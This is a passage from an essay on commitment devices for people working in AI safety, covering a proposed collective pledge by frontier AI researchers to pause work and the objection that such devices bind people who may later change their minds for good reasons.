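An employee may also ignore her conditions because she thinks the company would replace her. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge meant to address this problem. Staff would publicly promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the leading companies signed too. The proposal begins with a survey to find out whether they would sign any version of the pledge.

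Signers of such a pledge would give up little unless enough others joined, which makes it easier to sign but harder to interpret. If the threshold N is 1,000 and forty people have signed, some of them may be counting on never having to act. With a lower threshold, signing would be better evidence of commitment, but the pledge would slow the companies less.

Nobody appears to have tested whether written conditions make people more likely to quit. In the closest study that Giné and colleagues cite, 37 of 51 business students chose to set themselves binding coursework deadlines. Deadlines improved their work, although the students didn't always choose the best dates. Ines might also choose the wrong conditions, so she should reread them once a year, preferably not in the month before a vesting date.

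### Binding someone who may know better

The main objection to using commitment devices for a cause is that the person they bind may later have good reasons to abandon it. Ruth could well discover that AI is safer than she thought, or that another danger is worse. The smoking and savings experiments don't address this objection, because a smoker who signs a contract to quit is very unlikely to discover later that smoking is good for him.

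The EA Forum's article *Value drift* says that drift can be desirable because people may become wiser over time, but the model earlier in this section counts everyone who stops as a loss, including someone who has correctly concluded that their work was useless. If half of all departures were like that, a device that prevented every departure would do much less good than the model implies, and would keep some people in jobs where they were wasting their time.

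Meissner's answer is to list, in the letter to your future self, the value changes you would accept, such as those that come from being better informed. This makes it harder to pass off a convenient change as a wise one. But a 25-year-old can't list arguments she hasn't heard yet, and if she accepts only conclusions she can already imagine, she will rule out the discoveries that would teach her most. Ruth would do better to write down how she should change her mind. For example, she could commit to explaining any new view to someone who disagrees with it, then waiting three months before acting on it.

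The devices also differ in how much they restrict her later choices. If Ruth caps her spending and later decides that pandemics are a greater danger than AI, she can use the savings to work on pandemics. A narrow qualification in AI safety would be much less useful to her. Since she is unsure which cause matters most, as well as whether she will stay committed, she should generally prefer devices that preserve her ability to do good over those that commit her to one way of doing it.

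The objection is weaker when people can foresee a particular temptation. Ines knows before she starts that she will soon have a large financial reason to think well of her employer. She will later know more about the company but be less impartial, so she has good reason to give a friend some say in the decision. If she decides in her third year that the company is safe after all, the friend could ask what she has learned that would have convinced her before she owned any shares.
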